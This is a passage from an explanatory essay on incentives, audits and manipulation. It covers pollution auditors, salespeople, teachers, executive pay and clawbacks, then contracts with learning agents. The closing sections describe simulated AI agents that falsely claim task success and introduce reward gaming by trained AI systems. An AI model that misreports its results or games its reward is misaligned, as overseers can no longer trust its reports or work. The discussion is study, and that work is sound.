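Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the control plants, which were still under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

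The treatment reduced these false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also removed nearly 70% of the gap between reported and actual pollution levels. Some misreporting continued. Treatment auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Treatment plants then polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. This gap partly reflects very high readings at a few control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

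Better audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, where accurate reports were most likely to bring severe action from the regulator, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities.

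The experiment cannot separate the effects of the treatment's parts, because every treatment plant received all of them. Random assignment and central payment stopped plants from rewarding lenient auditors with repeat business, a legal form of the bribe in Tirole's model. The back-checks corresponded to Kofman and Lawarrée's external auditor. Higher fees covered the cost of real measurements and gave auditors more to lose if they were caught. Duflo and colleagues expected these parts to work poorly alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

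Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which provides separate evidence about its effect. Pollution levels in treatment reports had been falling but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, while reports from control plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported control plants more accurately after a back-check at one of their other plants.

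Some audit firms worked for treatment and control plants at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant. Attracting more honest auditors therefore can't explain the difference. Neither can extra income alone, since a firm could have spent it on better audits at both kinds of plant.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

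The results are strong evidence that the audited party should not choose and pay its auditor. They are much weaker evidence on whether a company should separate its pay and audit committees, because shareholders' representatives sit on both. Answering that question requires weighing the three mechanisms against each other.

| Mechanism | Separate bodies are better when | One body is better when |
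|---|---|---|
| Information | The executive owns little of the company and fears dismissal, and her advisers keep what she tells them to themselves | She would share information anyway, or overseers need it to judge her |
| Collusion | Hiding one piece of evidence is worth little once another comes out, and the overseers don't collude with each other | Overseers would collude with each other, or each would know too little to uncover anything |
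| Commitment | The company would skip audits it needs, but can bind itself to an outside auditor's contract | The company can commit to its own audits, or an outside auditor would sell or stage findings |

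## What field data show about pay, manipulation and committee overlap

People who manipulate a performance measure try to hide it, so researchers usually infer manipulation from patterns in the data. This works best in jobs where many small pieces of work are recorded. A chief executive publishes only a few earnings reports a year, and the directors who set her pay also influence how closely anyone checks those reports. The evidence on executives is therefore weaker than that on salespeople and teachers.

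### Software deals and test answers

Software companies often pay a higher commission rate to salespeople who sell more in a quarter. Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical schedule, with rates of 2% at sales of $100,000, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and 25% at $8 million.

Suppose each rate applies to everything sold that quarter, and a salesperson has two deals of $600,000, one for this quarter and one for the next. If she signs them in separate quarters, she earns $30,000 on each. If she offers the second customer 20% off to sign now, her sales this quarter come to $1.08 million and she earns $86,400 instead of $60,000. The company gives up $120,000 in revenue and pays her $26,400 more.

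Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to much lower prices in quarters when the commission schedule gave them a reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over about seven years, according to Kwak's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014).

The vendor might not gain 6–8% by dropping the schedule, because high rates at the top may also attract good salespeople and make them work harder. An audit would not help, since both the deals and the discounts are genuine. A constant commission rate would remove the reason to move deals between quarters.

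Teachers who alter their pupils' answers falsify the performance measure itself. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of this in Chicago's public schools: unexpected swings in a class's scores, such as a large gain that disappeared the next year, and suspicious answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely run of answers. They estimate that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's summary of the research, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, gives a range of 3–5% and reports that the data came from the Iowa Test in grades three to seven. Both estimates probably miss teachers who cheated more carefully.

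Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about sharp cutoffs, where a few altered answers can decide whether a class or school passes.

In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt tested their method by having more than 100 classrooms take a second test in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had marked as likely cheaters. Classrooms chosen at random kept their gains, as did classrooms with large gains but no suspicious signs. If luck had produced those large gains, they should have shrunk too. However, a retest cannot detect distortion, because pupils whose teacher has drilled them for the test will do well both times.

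The timing of a bonus can also affect gaming. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a field experiment at 294 car dealerships that randomly divided $66 million in bonuses between payment in advance and payment afterwards. Dealers paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million of revenue over four months, although behavioural economists had expected it to increase sales because people dislike losing money they already have. In a summary of the study, Pierce attributes such effects to a stronger incentive for gaming. If a possible loss motivates people more than an equal gain, prepayment resembles an increase in b, which encourages manipulation as well as work.

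Managers who set other people's targets may do so with their own targets in mind. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 companies. A manager close to her own quota has a personal reason to lower a weak salesperson's quota and to keep him, since a vacant post brings in no sales. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. The directors in Laux and Laux's model also set incentives partly in their own interest.

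### Shares, options and false accounts

Three studies published in 2006 asked whether executives with more shares and options misreport more, and did not agree.

*CEO Incentives and Earnings Management*, by Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon, used *discretionary accruals* to measure manipulation. Accruals are the part of earnings that the company has not received or paid in cash, such as sales on credit. Researchers estimate how large accruals should be from figures such as sales and assets, and treat the unexplained remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a sign of earnings management. Bergstresser and Philippon found more earnings management at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. In years of high accruals, chief executives also exercised unusually many options, and insiders sold large numbers of shares.

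Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia, in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, studied instead companies that later had to correct their accounts. Misreporting was more likely when the value of the executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no significant link between misreporting and shares, salary or bonuses. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains if the price rises but cannot lose more than the option's value if it collapses after a scandal.

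Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew, in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that American regulators had accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups that had not been accused. The researchers found no consistent link between equity pay and accusations of fraud.

The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Discretionary accruals can pick up mild manipulation, but they can also reflect an unusual year in an honest company. Companies sometimes correct their accounts because of innocent mistakes. Fraud accusations are more serious, but they are rare and depend on which cases the regulator pursues.

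A more basic problem is that companies choose how to pay their executives. Suppose companies differ only in how hard their accounts are to falsify. In the earlier model, where a report is part work and part falsification, a company with k = 0.25 sets b at 0.2 and gets 0.8 units of falsification. A company with k = 4 sets b at 0.8 and gets 0.2 units. Raising b at any one of these companies would increase falsification. But if we plot falsification against b for many such companies, we get a straight line with a slope of −1, which could be misread as evidence that strong incentives reduce falsification.

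The bias can also go the other way. A young, fast-growing company may pay mostly in options and also have accounts that require a lot of judgement. It would then have high equity pay and many accounting errors even if neither caused the other.

Another difficulty is that monitoring responds to pay. In Laux and Laux's example with linear pay, raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces inflation of the measure from 0.131 to 0.100 because the audit committee monitors more closely. If monitoring had stayed the same, inflation would have risen to 0.218. Shareholders considering a larger bonus need to know the overall effect, including the change in monitoring. A researcher who wants to know whether bonuses tempt executives has to hold monitoring constant, which is hard when much of it consists of how carefully a few directors read the accounts.

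In *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010), Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker matched chief executives who had different equity incentives but ran companies that were alike in observable ways. They found no positive link between equity incentives and accounting irregularities, and some evidence of a negative one. Matching controls only for differences that researchers can observe, which may not include how hard a company's accounts are to falsify.

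*The Relation between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and two colleagues, 2013) separated how much an executive's holdings gain when the share price rises from how much they gain when it becomes more volatile. Misreporting tends to raise the price but also makes it riskier, so a risk-averse executive with many shares has reasons both for and against it. Options reward volatility as well as a higher price. The study found a strong link between misreporting and the reward for volatility, which also accounted for the apparent effect of the reward for a higher price. This fits Burns and Kedia's result for options and helps explain why studies of total equity pay disagree.

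Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies cut investment growth when more of the chief executive's shares and options were about to vest. Boards had usually fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's present investment opportunities. Of these studies, it therefore gives the best reason to believe that pay causes the behaviour, but it concerns real cuts and is weaker evidence about false accounts. The finding is consistent with Marinovic and Varas's model, which implies more short-termism when little of an executive's pay remains deferred.

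### How boards treat managed earnings

Boards do not have to base bonuses on earnings as reported. In *Compensation committee attributes and the treatment of earnings management in bonuses*, Carter and Lynch (2012) separately analyzed S&P 500 companies and found that 83% based annual incentives on a formula. At 68% of those companies, the compensation committee could adjust the result afterwards.

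Committees seem to use this freedom only partly. In a sample of large American companies from 2006 to 2010, Carter and Lynch found that cash incentive pay rose with positive discretionary accruals but did not fall with negative ones. This weakens the main advantage of linear pay, because an executive who reports some of next year's earnings this year gains if the board overlooks the reversal.

Boards set pay more carefully for executives who are about to leave. Carter and Lynch describe a study of voluntary departures between 1995 and 2005, in which Huson and three colleagues found that positive accruals added less to pay in the chief executive's last year. Committees also protected departing executives who kept up discretionary spending, such as marketing. Committees therefore appear to know that executives are most tempted to manipulate their results near the end of their tenure.

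### When the same directors set pay and check the accounts

Overlap between the compensation and audit committees might change an executive's pay for two main reasons. Under *cost-shifting*, proposed by Laux and Laux, directors on both committees avoid strong incentives because of the extra monitoring they would have to do. Under *shared knowledge*, directors on the audit committee learn which figures an executive can influence and use that knowledge when they set her pay.

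Both explanations predict that overlap will make pay depend less on figures that executives can manipulate, and most studies find this. In 2009 Udi Hoitash and Rani Hoitash found weaker incentive pay where the committees overlapped. In *Compensation/audit committee overlap and the design of compensation systems* (2009), Zheng and Cullinan found that S&P 500 companies with overlapping committees paid less in options from 1997 to 2005. They found no relation between overlap and cash pay. They suggest that directors learn on the audit committee that options encourage misstatements. But directors who want to avoid extra auditing would also cut options, so the result fits both explanations.

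The largest of these studies, *Board Committee Overlap and the Use of Earnings in CEO Compensation Contracts* (Carter, Lynch and Martin, 2022), used the bonus terms that companies disclose to shareholders. The sample covered more than 1,100 companies between 2006 and 2016, according to Boston College (2022), where Carter teaches. Companies with overlapping directors relied less on earnings when they set bonuses and more on measures that are harder to manage. The overall level of performance-based cash bonuses did not change.

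Laux and Laux's model has only one performance measure, so a board can reduce the temptation to manipulate only by weakening incentives. Real boards can choose a different measure, and Carter and colleagues' results suggest that they do. This may also explain why Zheng and Cullinan found no change in cash pay, since a study of total amounts would not detect a change in the measures used to set them.

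Tying pay to a measure that is harder to manipulate than earnings does not always reduce manipulation. Boston College gives customer satisfaction as an example of a measure boards can use instead of earnings. An audit committee spends its time on financial reports, so a director who wants less work would prefer pay to depend on something else. But somebody still has to check the new measure. An audit of earnings, for example, would not necessarily have revealed the sham accounts at Wells Fargo.

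Carter and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at financial expertise. If knowledge were the explanation, accountants on the compensation committee should have a similar effect to directors who also sit on the audit committee. They concluded that overlap, not expertise, explained their results.

In the earlier draft by Carter and Lynch, companies with only an overlapping director gave less weight to positive discretionary accruals than companies with neither an overlapping director nor an accounting expert. Companies with only an accounting expert gave more weight to negative discretionary accruals and to the part of earnings that seemed unmanipulated. Companies with both showed no difference from those with neither. In a related test, bonuses depended less on earnings if the company had a history of high discretionary accruals, but only where the committees overlapped.

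These results favour cost-shifting, since an accountant who does not sit on the audit committee has no extra work to avoid. They are not conclusive, because such an accountant has general accounting knowledge but lacks a committee member's knowledge of which of the company's estimates are easiest to manipulate. Carter and Lynch make the same distinction. They also warn that discretionary accruals may be a poor measure of earnings management, in which case the tests would provide little evidence about either explanation.

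In 2012, Nandini Chandar, Hsihui Chang and Xiaochuan Zheng published a study of financial reporting quality covering 1,032 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year). Reporting was better where the committees overlapped, and best at an intermediate level of overlap.

Shared knowledge can explain this pattern. A few directors who sit on both committees can tell the compensation committee what they know, but if everyone sits on both, the directors may be too busy to do either job well. Cost-shifting can explain why overlap improves reporting, because in Laux and Laux's model a single board has less inflation than separate committees when auditors care little about the company. But it explains the peak less well. With a quadratic monitoring cost and no direct damage from manipulation, inflation rises and then falls as b increases, so it can be highest at an intermediate level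 of overlap but not lowest. A sample that mixes different kinds of company could still produce the peak, so the peak is only modest support for shared knowledge.

### How directors come to sit on both committees

Companies choose their committee members, and the reasons for their choices may also affect pay and reporting. A small board often has to put the same directors on both committees. Small boards are more common at smaller companies, which may have simpler accounts and rely less on options. Overlap would then be correlated with fewer options and better reporting even if it caused neither.

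A board may also put its most diligent directors on both committees. These directors would improve the accounts whichever committees they sat on, and researchers cannot easily measure diligence.

Another kind of selection could lead studies that find better accounts at companies with overlap to understate its benefit. In Laux and Laux's model, shareholders want more overlap when directors are friendly to the executive, and friendly directors monitor less. Companies with overlap would then tend to have worse accounts for reasons unrelated to the overlap itself.

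Carter and colleagues report that companies' general tendency towards overlapping committees does not explain their findings. That makes board size and similar traits a less likely explanation, although it cannot rule out unmeasured traits. Boards are unlikely to let researchers assign directors at random, the way the regulator in Gujarat assigned auditors. A more realistic test would compare companies before and after an overlapping director dies or reaches a fixed retirement age. The company would still choose the replacement, but not the timing of the vacancy.

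### The committee rules behind the data

American rules restrict who can sit on each committee but allow the same director to sit on both. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, every member of a listed company's audit committee must be an outside director who meets extra standards of independence. For example, a member may not take consulting fees from the company.

In 2004 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require independent compensation committees too, although NASDAQ let a company without such a committee leave pay to its independent directors. Both exchanges also required most of the board to be independent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to tighten the standards for compensation committees.

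These changes make the studies harder to compare. For part of Zheng and Cullinan's period, audit committees faced stricter independence rules than compensation committees did. A director who sat on both was therefore more likely to be independent than one who sat only on the compensation committee, and independence, rather than overlap, may explain the lower option pay. Carter and colleagues' data begin in 2006, when both committees already had to be independent, so independence is less likely to explain their result.

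The effect of independence itself is uncertain. Carter and Lynch cite a 2009 study by Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein, who found that pay fell more after the new rules at companies whose boards had been less independent. They did not find a similar effect for the independence of the compensation committee alone.

### The clawback rule

Since 2023, American listed companies have also needed a policy for recovering bonuses based on incorrect accounts. The SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022 under the Dodd-Frank Act, covers the bonuses of current and former executives over the previous three years. A company must recover the excess even if the error was an honest mistake or the correction is small, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026).

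The rule is a weak deterrent on its own because it takes back only the excess. In the earlier audit model, a penalty no larger than the gain deters an executive only if she is certain to be caught. Otherwise she sometimes keeps the extra bonus, and she is never worse off for trying unless she also risks dismissal or prosecution.

A clawback still has an advantage over a smaller bonus, because it reduces the reward for falsification without reducing the reward for work. In the model where a report is part work and part falsification, suppose that k = 1 and the company recovers the pay for falsified results 20% of the time. The best sensitivity then rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and the joint surplus from 0.25 to 0.30. Falsification falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the company uses the protection to offer stronger incentives. Researchers who looked only for more accurate accounts would therefore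 miss most of the benefit.

The rule also does not cover real earnings management, because the accounts are correct and the company has nothing to restate. Like a stricter auditor, the rule may therefore lead some executives to cut research instead of altering the accounts.

Figures from the data firm Deep Quarry, published in National Law Review, show that companies have so far recovered pay after few corrections.

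| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported correcting an error | 289 | 235 |
| Companies that marked a correction as needing a recovery analysis | 53 | 90 |
| Clawbacks under the rule | 2 | 8 |

Another four companies said in 2025 that they were still working out whether they had to recover anything. Many corrections do not affect the figures that determine bonuses, and some raise the original earnings, so the small number of clawbacks does not show that companies are evading the rule.

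On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed a large reduction in what companies must disclose about executive pay. Companies would still have to recover excess pay, because the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to be amended. But the proposal would remove the boxes about errors and recovery analyses from the front of annual reports, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026). Clawback disclosures would cover only the chief executive and the finance chief, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026). The current requirements remain in force. If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, the new rules would first apply to most companies' 2029 statements to shareholders, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive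 and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

The proposal would also change the data available to researchers. Deep Quarry counts corrections from boxes that it would remove. Carter and colleagues used data from the table of plan-based awards, which the SEC would replace, according to National Law Review's *Early "Black Friday" Gift to Reporting Companies* (2026). One of the new tables would follow each equity award from grant to vesting or exercise, which could help researchers study how executives behave when their shares are about to vest. Under a separate proposal from May 2026, about 81% of public companies would qualify for much lighter pay disclosure, according to Morrison & Foerster (2026). If the SEC adopts that proposal, researchers may find it hard to study committee overlap at smaller companies, where a shortage of directors makes overlap most likely.

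## Agents that learn how to respond to a contract

A new salesperson usually learns how to respond to a commission schedule by trying several approaches and repeating the ones that paid. Software that chooses actions for a company often learns in the same way. The models so far assume instead that the agent already knows the contract and how each action affects the measure, and picks the action that is best for her. An agent that learns by trial and error responds to what its past actions earned, so a principal may gain by changing the contract along the way.

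### Regret and mean-based learning

Suppose the principal offers a contract in each of T rounds, and the agent chooses an action each time. The agent's *regret* is what it would have earned by repeating the single best action in every round, minus what it earned. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever contracts the principal offers. If the contract never changes, such an agent soon responds almost as well as one that knew everything from the start, and the classical results hold.

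Many simple learning algorithms are also *mean-based*. The agent keeps a total of what each action would have earned so far, and it rarely takes an action whose total is far below the highest. More exactly, if an action's total is more than γT below another's, the agent takes that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

Suppose working costs the agent 0.2 and always succeeds, while idling costs nothing and never succeeds. The principal pays 0.5 per success for 100 rounds and then stops paying. By then, working has a net total of 30 and idling has zero. Each unpaid round of work reduces working's total by 0.2, so the agent keeps working for about another 150 rounds. In general, n rounds at pay α and cost c lead to about n(α − c)/c rounds of unpaid work.

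The agent loses the 30 it had earned and ends up with nothing. It still has no regret, because regret compares its earnings only with those from a single fixed action, and always working and always idling would both have earned zero. It could have kept the 30 by stopping when the pay stopped, but that would have meant switching actions.

The principal doesn't gain either. She pays 50 for 250 successes, or 0.2 each, and could have got the same work with a constant payment of 0.2.

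### Paying first and stopping later

The principal can gain when the agent has a third action. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which success is worth 1 to the principal. Full effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and idling never succeeds. Under a fixed contract, the principal can pay 1/3 per success for moderate effort or 2/3 for full effort. Either way, she keeps 1/3 per round on average.

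Suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. When the pay stops, full and moderate effort have almost the same total payoff. An unpaid round of full effort costs the agent three times as much as one of moderate effort, so the agent drops to moderate effort and keeps to it until the end.

| | Pay for success | Effort | Principal's profit per round | Agent's payoff per round |
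|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.67 | Full | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Second half | 0 | Moderate | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Average | 0.33 | | 0.42 | 0 |

The principal earns a quarter more than under the best fixed contract because a mean-based agent in effect responds to the average pay offered so far. That average falls to 1/3 by the last round, just enough for moderate effort, but the agent has spent half its time on full effort.

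Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall contract*, because the agent falls through its possible actions after the pay stops. They prove that no other sequence of linear contracts earns the principal more from a mean-based agent. The main step in the proof is to move payments earlier. A principal who pays a little in a late round can get more work for the same money by offering it sooner, while the agent is still close to choosing a higher effort. The same pattern is best when a project has many possible outcomes, provided the principal only scales one payment schedule up or down. If she can also change the schedule's shape, she can sometimes do better.

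A free-fall contract can leave the agent better off too. Suppose the agent has four levels of effort, which succeed with probability 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 and cost 0, 0.04, 0.19 and 0.385. The best fixed contract pays 0.1 per success. The agent chooses the second level and earns nothing after the cost of effort, and the principal keeps 0.36. Under the best free-fall contract, the principal pays 0.65 per success for about 77% of the rounds and then stops paying. She earns 0.43 on average and the agent earns 0.16. Paying enough for full effort in every round would give too much to the agent, but the principal can afford to do it for part of the time. Guruganesh and colleagues show that both sides can gain in a range of cases, and that the gains can grow without limit as the number of actions increases.

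The scheme depends on the principal knowing when the relationship will end. In the three-action example, if the relationship lasted twice as long as she expected and she kept paying nothing, the agent would eventually idle and her average profit would be 0.21. Guruganesh and colleagues find that the advantage she can guarantee over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

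The principal also has to be right about how the agent learns. If the agent noticed immediately that the pay had stopped, it would idle for the whole second half, and she would average only 0.17, half of what a fixed contract would have earned her.

### Which kinds of learning limit exploitation

An agent that meets a stricter standard of learning is protected against this kind of exploitation. It has low *swap regret* if it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it took that action. In the three-action example, replacing moderate effort with idling would have saved the agent 1/6 in every unpaid round, so its swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is zero. Against an agent with vanishing swap regret, the principal can do no better than the best fixed contract.

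This protection may not benefit the agent. In the four-action example, a no-swap-regret learner would face the fixed contract and earn nothing, while the cruder mean-based learner earns 0.16.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, measure how much the principal's payoff can differ from U\*, her payoff when the agent always responds perfectly. Their framework covers contracts and persuasion, where the principal influences the agent by choosing what information to reveal. The principal makes no commitments and can respond in each round to the strategy the agent has already chosen.

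Let δ be the agent's average regret per round. The principal can guarantee herself U\* minus an amount proportional to √δ by using a single fixed strategy. If δ instead measures swap regret, she can earn at most U\* plus an amount proportional to δ. When δ is small, √δ is much larger than δ, so she can lose much more from imperfect learning than she can gain.

The two-action example shows why. If the principal pays exactly 0.2, the agent is indifferent and may idle, so she adds a margin of ε. The agent then loses ε in each round it idles, so with an average regret of δ it can idle in a fraction δ/ε of the rounds. A larger margin makes idling rarer but costs the principal more. At δ = 0.0005, the best margin is about 0.02, the agent may idle in 2.5% of the rounds, and the principal may lose about 0.04 of her ideal profit of 0.8. In the best case for her, the agent would still work for 0.2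 − δ, and she would gain only 0.0005.

The upper limit holds only if the agent has no private information. Lin and Chen, citing earlier work, note that a principal can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret learner that has private information. An executive may well have private information about her own productivity, as in Beyer and colleagues' model.

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, question whether an agent should aim for low regret. A sophisticated agent might deliberately work less now so that the principal offers more later, and its regret could then be high. They avoid this problem by having the principal commit to a policy that ignores the agent's past responses, so the agent cannot influence later offers. They also find that both kinds of regret are too lenient towards a well-informed agent, which can have low regret while using its information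 only when it chooses. They propose a stricter standard that compares the agent's choices with what its information would have allowed.

### Choosing a language model under a linear contract

These results describe what happens over very many rounds. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) tested whether a learning algorithm reaches the predicted response in practice. Their agent is a contractor who answers questions with a language model. He chooses a cheap model or a more capable one and sets how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may produce. The client sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays him a share α of their value.

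In the theory, accuracy rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling that depends on the model. As α increases, the contractor buys more tokens for the cheap model until α reaches a threshold, where he switches to the better one. Sreenivas and Larson fitted accuracy curves to small, freely available models on mathematics problems and on questions from many subjects. For two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the predicted threshold on mathematics is 0.367. On the fitted curves, crossing it raises accuracy from about 47% to 70%, while the contractor uses fewer tokens. The client should offer just enough to cause the switch, because she then keeps the equivalent of about 45 points of accuracy, compared with at most 37 with the cheap model.

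The learner was a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the payoffs of options it has tried. It chose between language models that were not trained on the contract, and practised for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, with α drawn at random. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the theory predicted a threshold, and the algorithm's threshold was within about 16% of it. The threshold for the two Llama models was 0.409. In the other four comparisons, the theory predicted that one model would always be better, and the algorithm chose that model.

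Sreenivas and Larson gave the algorithm inputs that matched the mathematical form of the predicted payoffs. A version without these inputs showed similar trends but learned more slowly. A second algorithm, playing the client, also found a share close to the predicted best one, but by then the contractor had stopped learning. The experiment therefore supports the classical prediction for a stable contract but does not test whether a client could exploit a contractor that was still learning.

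### An agent with mistaken beliefs

An agent can also respond badly because it misunderstands its environment. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with fixed and possibly wrong beliefs about what each action leads to. The agent does not learn, and it chooses the best action according to those beliefs. The principal knows what each action actually leads to and pays the agent according to the outcome.

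Suppose work costs the agent 0.21 and leads to outcome A 90% of the time and outcome B 10% of the time, while idling leads to neither. If the agent knows these probabilities, the principal can pay 0.233 for A, which costs her 0.21 on average. If the agent wrongly believes that work leads to B 30% of the time, she can promise 0.7 for B and nothing for A. The agent again expects 0.21 and works, but receives only 0.07 on average.

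Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small simulated problems, each with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent had mistaken beliefs, it was promised more but received less, and the principal did better than when both sides knew the truth. The principal has to discover what the agent believes, so in their model she starts with a list of possible beliefs and updates their probabilities after seeing how the agent responds to each contract. An agent that also learned from experience would eventually notice how rarely B occurred, and the principal would lose her advantage.

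### A simulated contract with verification

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) includes false reports, unlike all the work described so far in this section, in which the agent chooses real actions and cannot falsify the outcome. The paper concerns personal AI agents, which keep a memory and work through a long series of tasks for one user. It proposes managing them somewhat like employees, with budgets, verified bonuses, performance reviews and promotions to greater authority.

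Su's main results come from a simulation in which each agent handled 3,000 tasks, repeated 20 times for each contract. Su reports a "gaming rate" of 0.333 when the agent earned a bonus for every success it claimed, and 0.115 under the full contract with verification. The last column of the table below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of failed tasks that passed as successes.

| Contract | Tasks that succeeded | Gaming rate | Failures that passed as successes |
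|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.544 | 0.333 | 73% |
| Bonus for claimed success, no checks | 0.547 | 0.333 | 74% |
| Bonus for verified success | 0.632 | 0.148 | 40% |
| Full contract | 0.811 | 0.115 | 61% |
| Full contract without verification | 0.810 | 0.137 | 72% |

The gaming rate falls from 0.333 to 0.115 under the full contract, and about nine-tenths of that fall remains when verification is removed. The rate falls mainly because the full contract assigns more capable models and more authority to difficult tasks, so the agent has fewer failures to lie about. The simpler contract with verified bonuses catches a larger share of false claims because it checks every task, while the full contract often skips the check to save money.

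Su defines the gaming rate as a share of claimed successes, but the reported figures match shares of all tasks. As shares of claimed successes, the rates would be about 0.38 and 0.12.

Su wrote a formula that sets the probability that a simulated agent attempts a false claim. The agents were not language models, and they did not learn to lie or to be honest. The probability depends on how closely the principal checks and how easy the task is to verify, but not on the bonus. Without checks it is 82%, whether a false claim earns the agent a large bonus or nothing. The simulation can therefore show how the assumptions combine, for instance that better allocation of resources reduces the number of false reports, but not that paying for unverified claims causes lying, or how much verification would reduce lying by a real system.

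Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 short tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting. Telling the models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. Sending valuable tasks to a stronger model, checking the answers and allowing one retry raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, but multiplied the estimated cost by 4.8. The models falsely claimed success in at most one of the 60 trials under any condition, so there was almost no gaming for a contract to reduce. The models were also not trained on rewards for their claims, and gaming would be more likely to develop under such training.

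### When a learning agent can falsify its reports

None of these works combines an agent that learns with a measure that it can manipulate.

| Work | Does the agent learn? | Can it manipulate the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Guruganesh and colleagues | Yes | No, only hidden effort |
| Lin and Chen | Yes | No |
| Sreenivas and Larson | Yes | No, only hidden effort and choice of model |
| Yılmaz and colleagues | No, it has fixed beliefs | No, only the choice of action |
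| Su | No, it follows set formulas | Yes, through false claims |

The definition of mean-based learning still suggests how such an agent would respond to audits. In the earlier audit model, a false report earned the executive 0.2, and she forfeited 1 if an audit caught her. If she knows the company audits more than 20% of reports, she reports honestly from the first day.

Suppose instead that a mean-based learner has filed false reports for 100 rounds without an audit, and that falsifying has earned it 20 more in total than honesty would have. If the company begins to audit 30% of reports, a false report earns 0.1 less than an honest one on average, and the agent takes about 200 rounds to become honest. At an audit rate of 70%, it takes about 40. An audit rate that would immediately deter a fully informed executive may therefore seem ineffective for a long time.

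The delay also helps the company. If it audits 30% of reports for the first 100 rounds, honest reporting builds up a lead of 10, and the agent remains honest for about 50 rounds after the audits stop. The company audits an average of 20% of reports over the 150 rounds, so it saves no audits compared with a known, constant rate. But it does not need the agent to believe a promise about future audits, because the agent responds only to past ones.

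These figures assume the agent can tell what a false report would have earned even in rounds when it reported honestly. An agent that learns only from the results of its own actions has to file a false report occasionally to find out whether the company is still checking.

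## Trained AI systems that game their reward

Most agents in the last section chose among a few fixed actions, but a large AI system can produce almost any text or computer program. Developers use *reinforcement learning* to shape what it produces. The system attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model's reward often comes from automatic tests of the code it writes, or from a second model, known as a *grader* or *reward model*, that rates its answers.

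*Reward gaming* is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to steer in circles around the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

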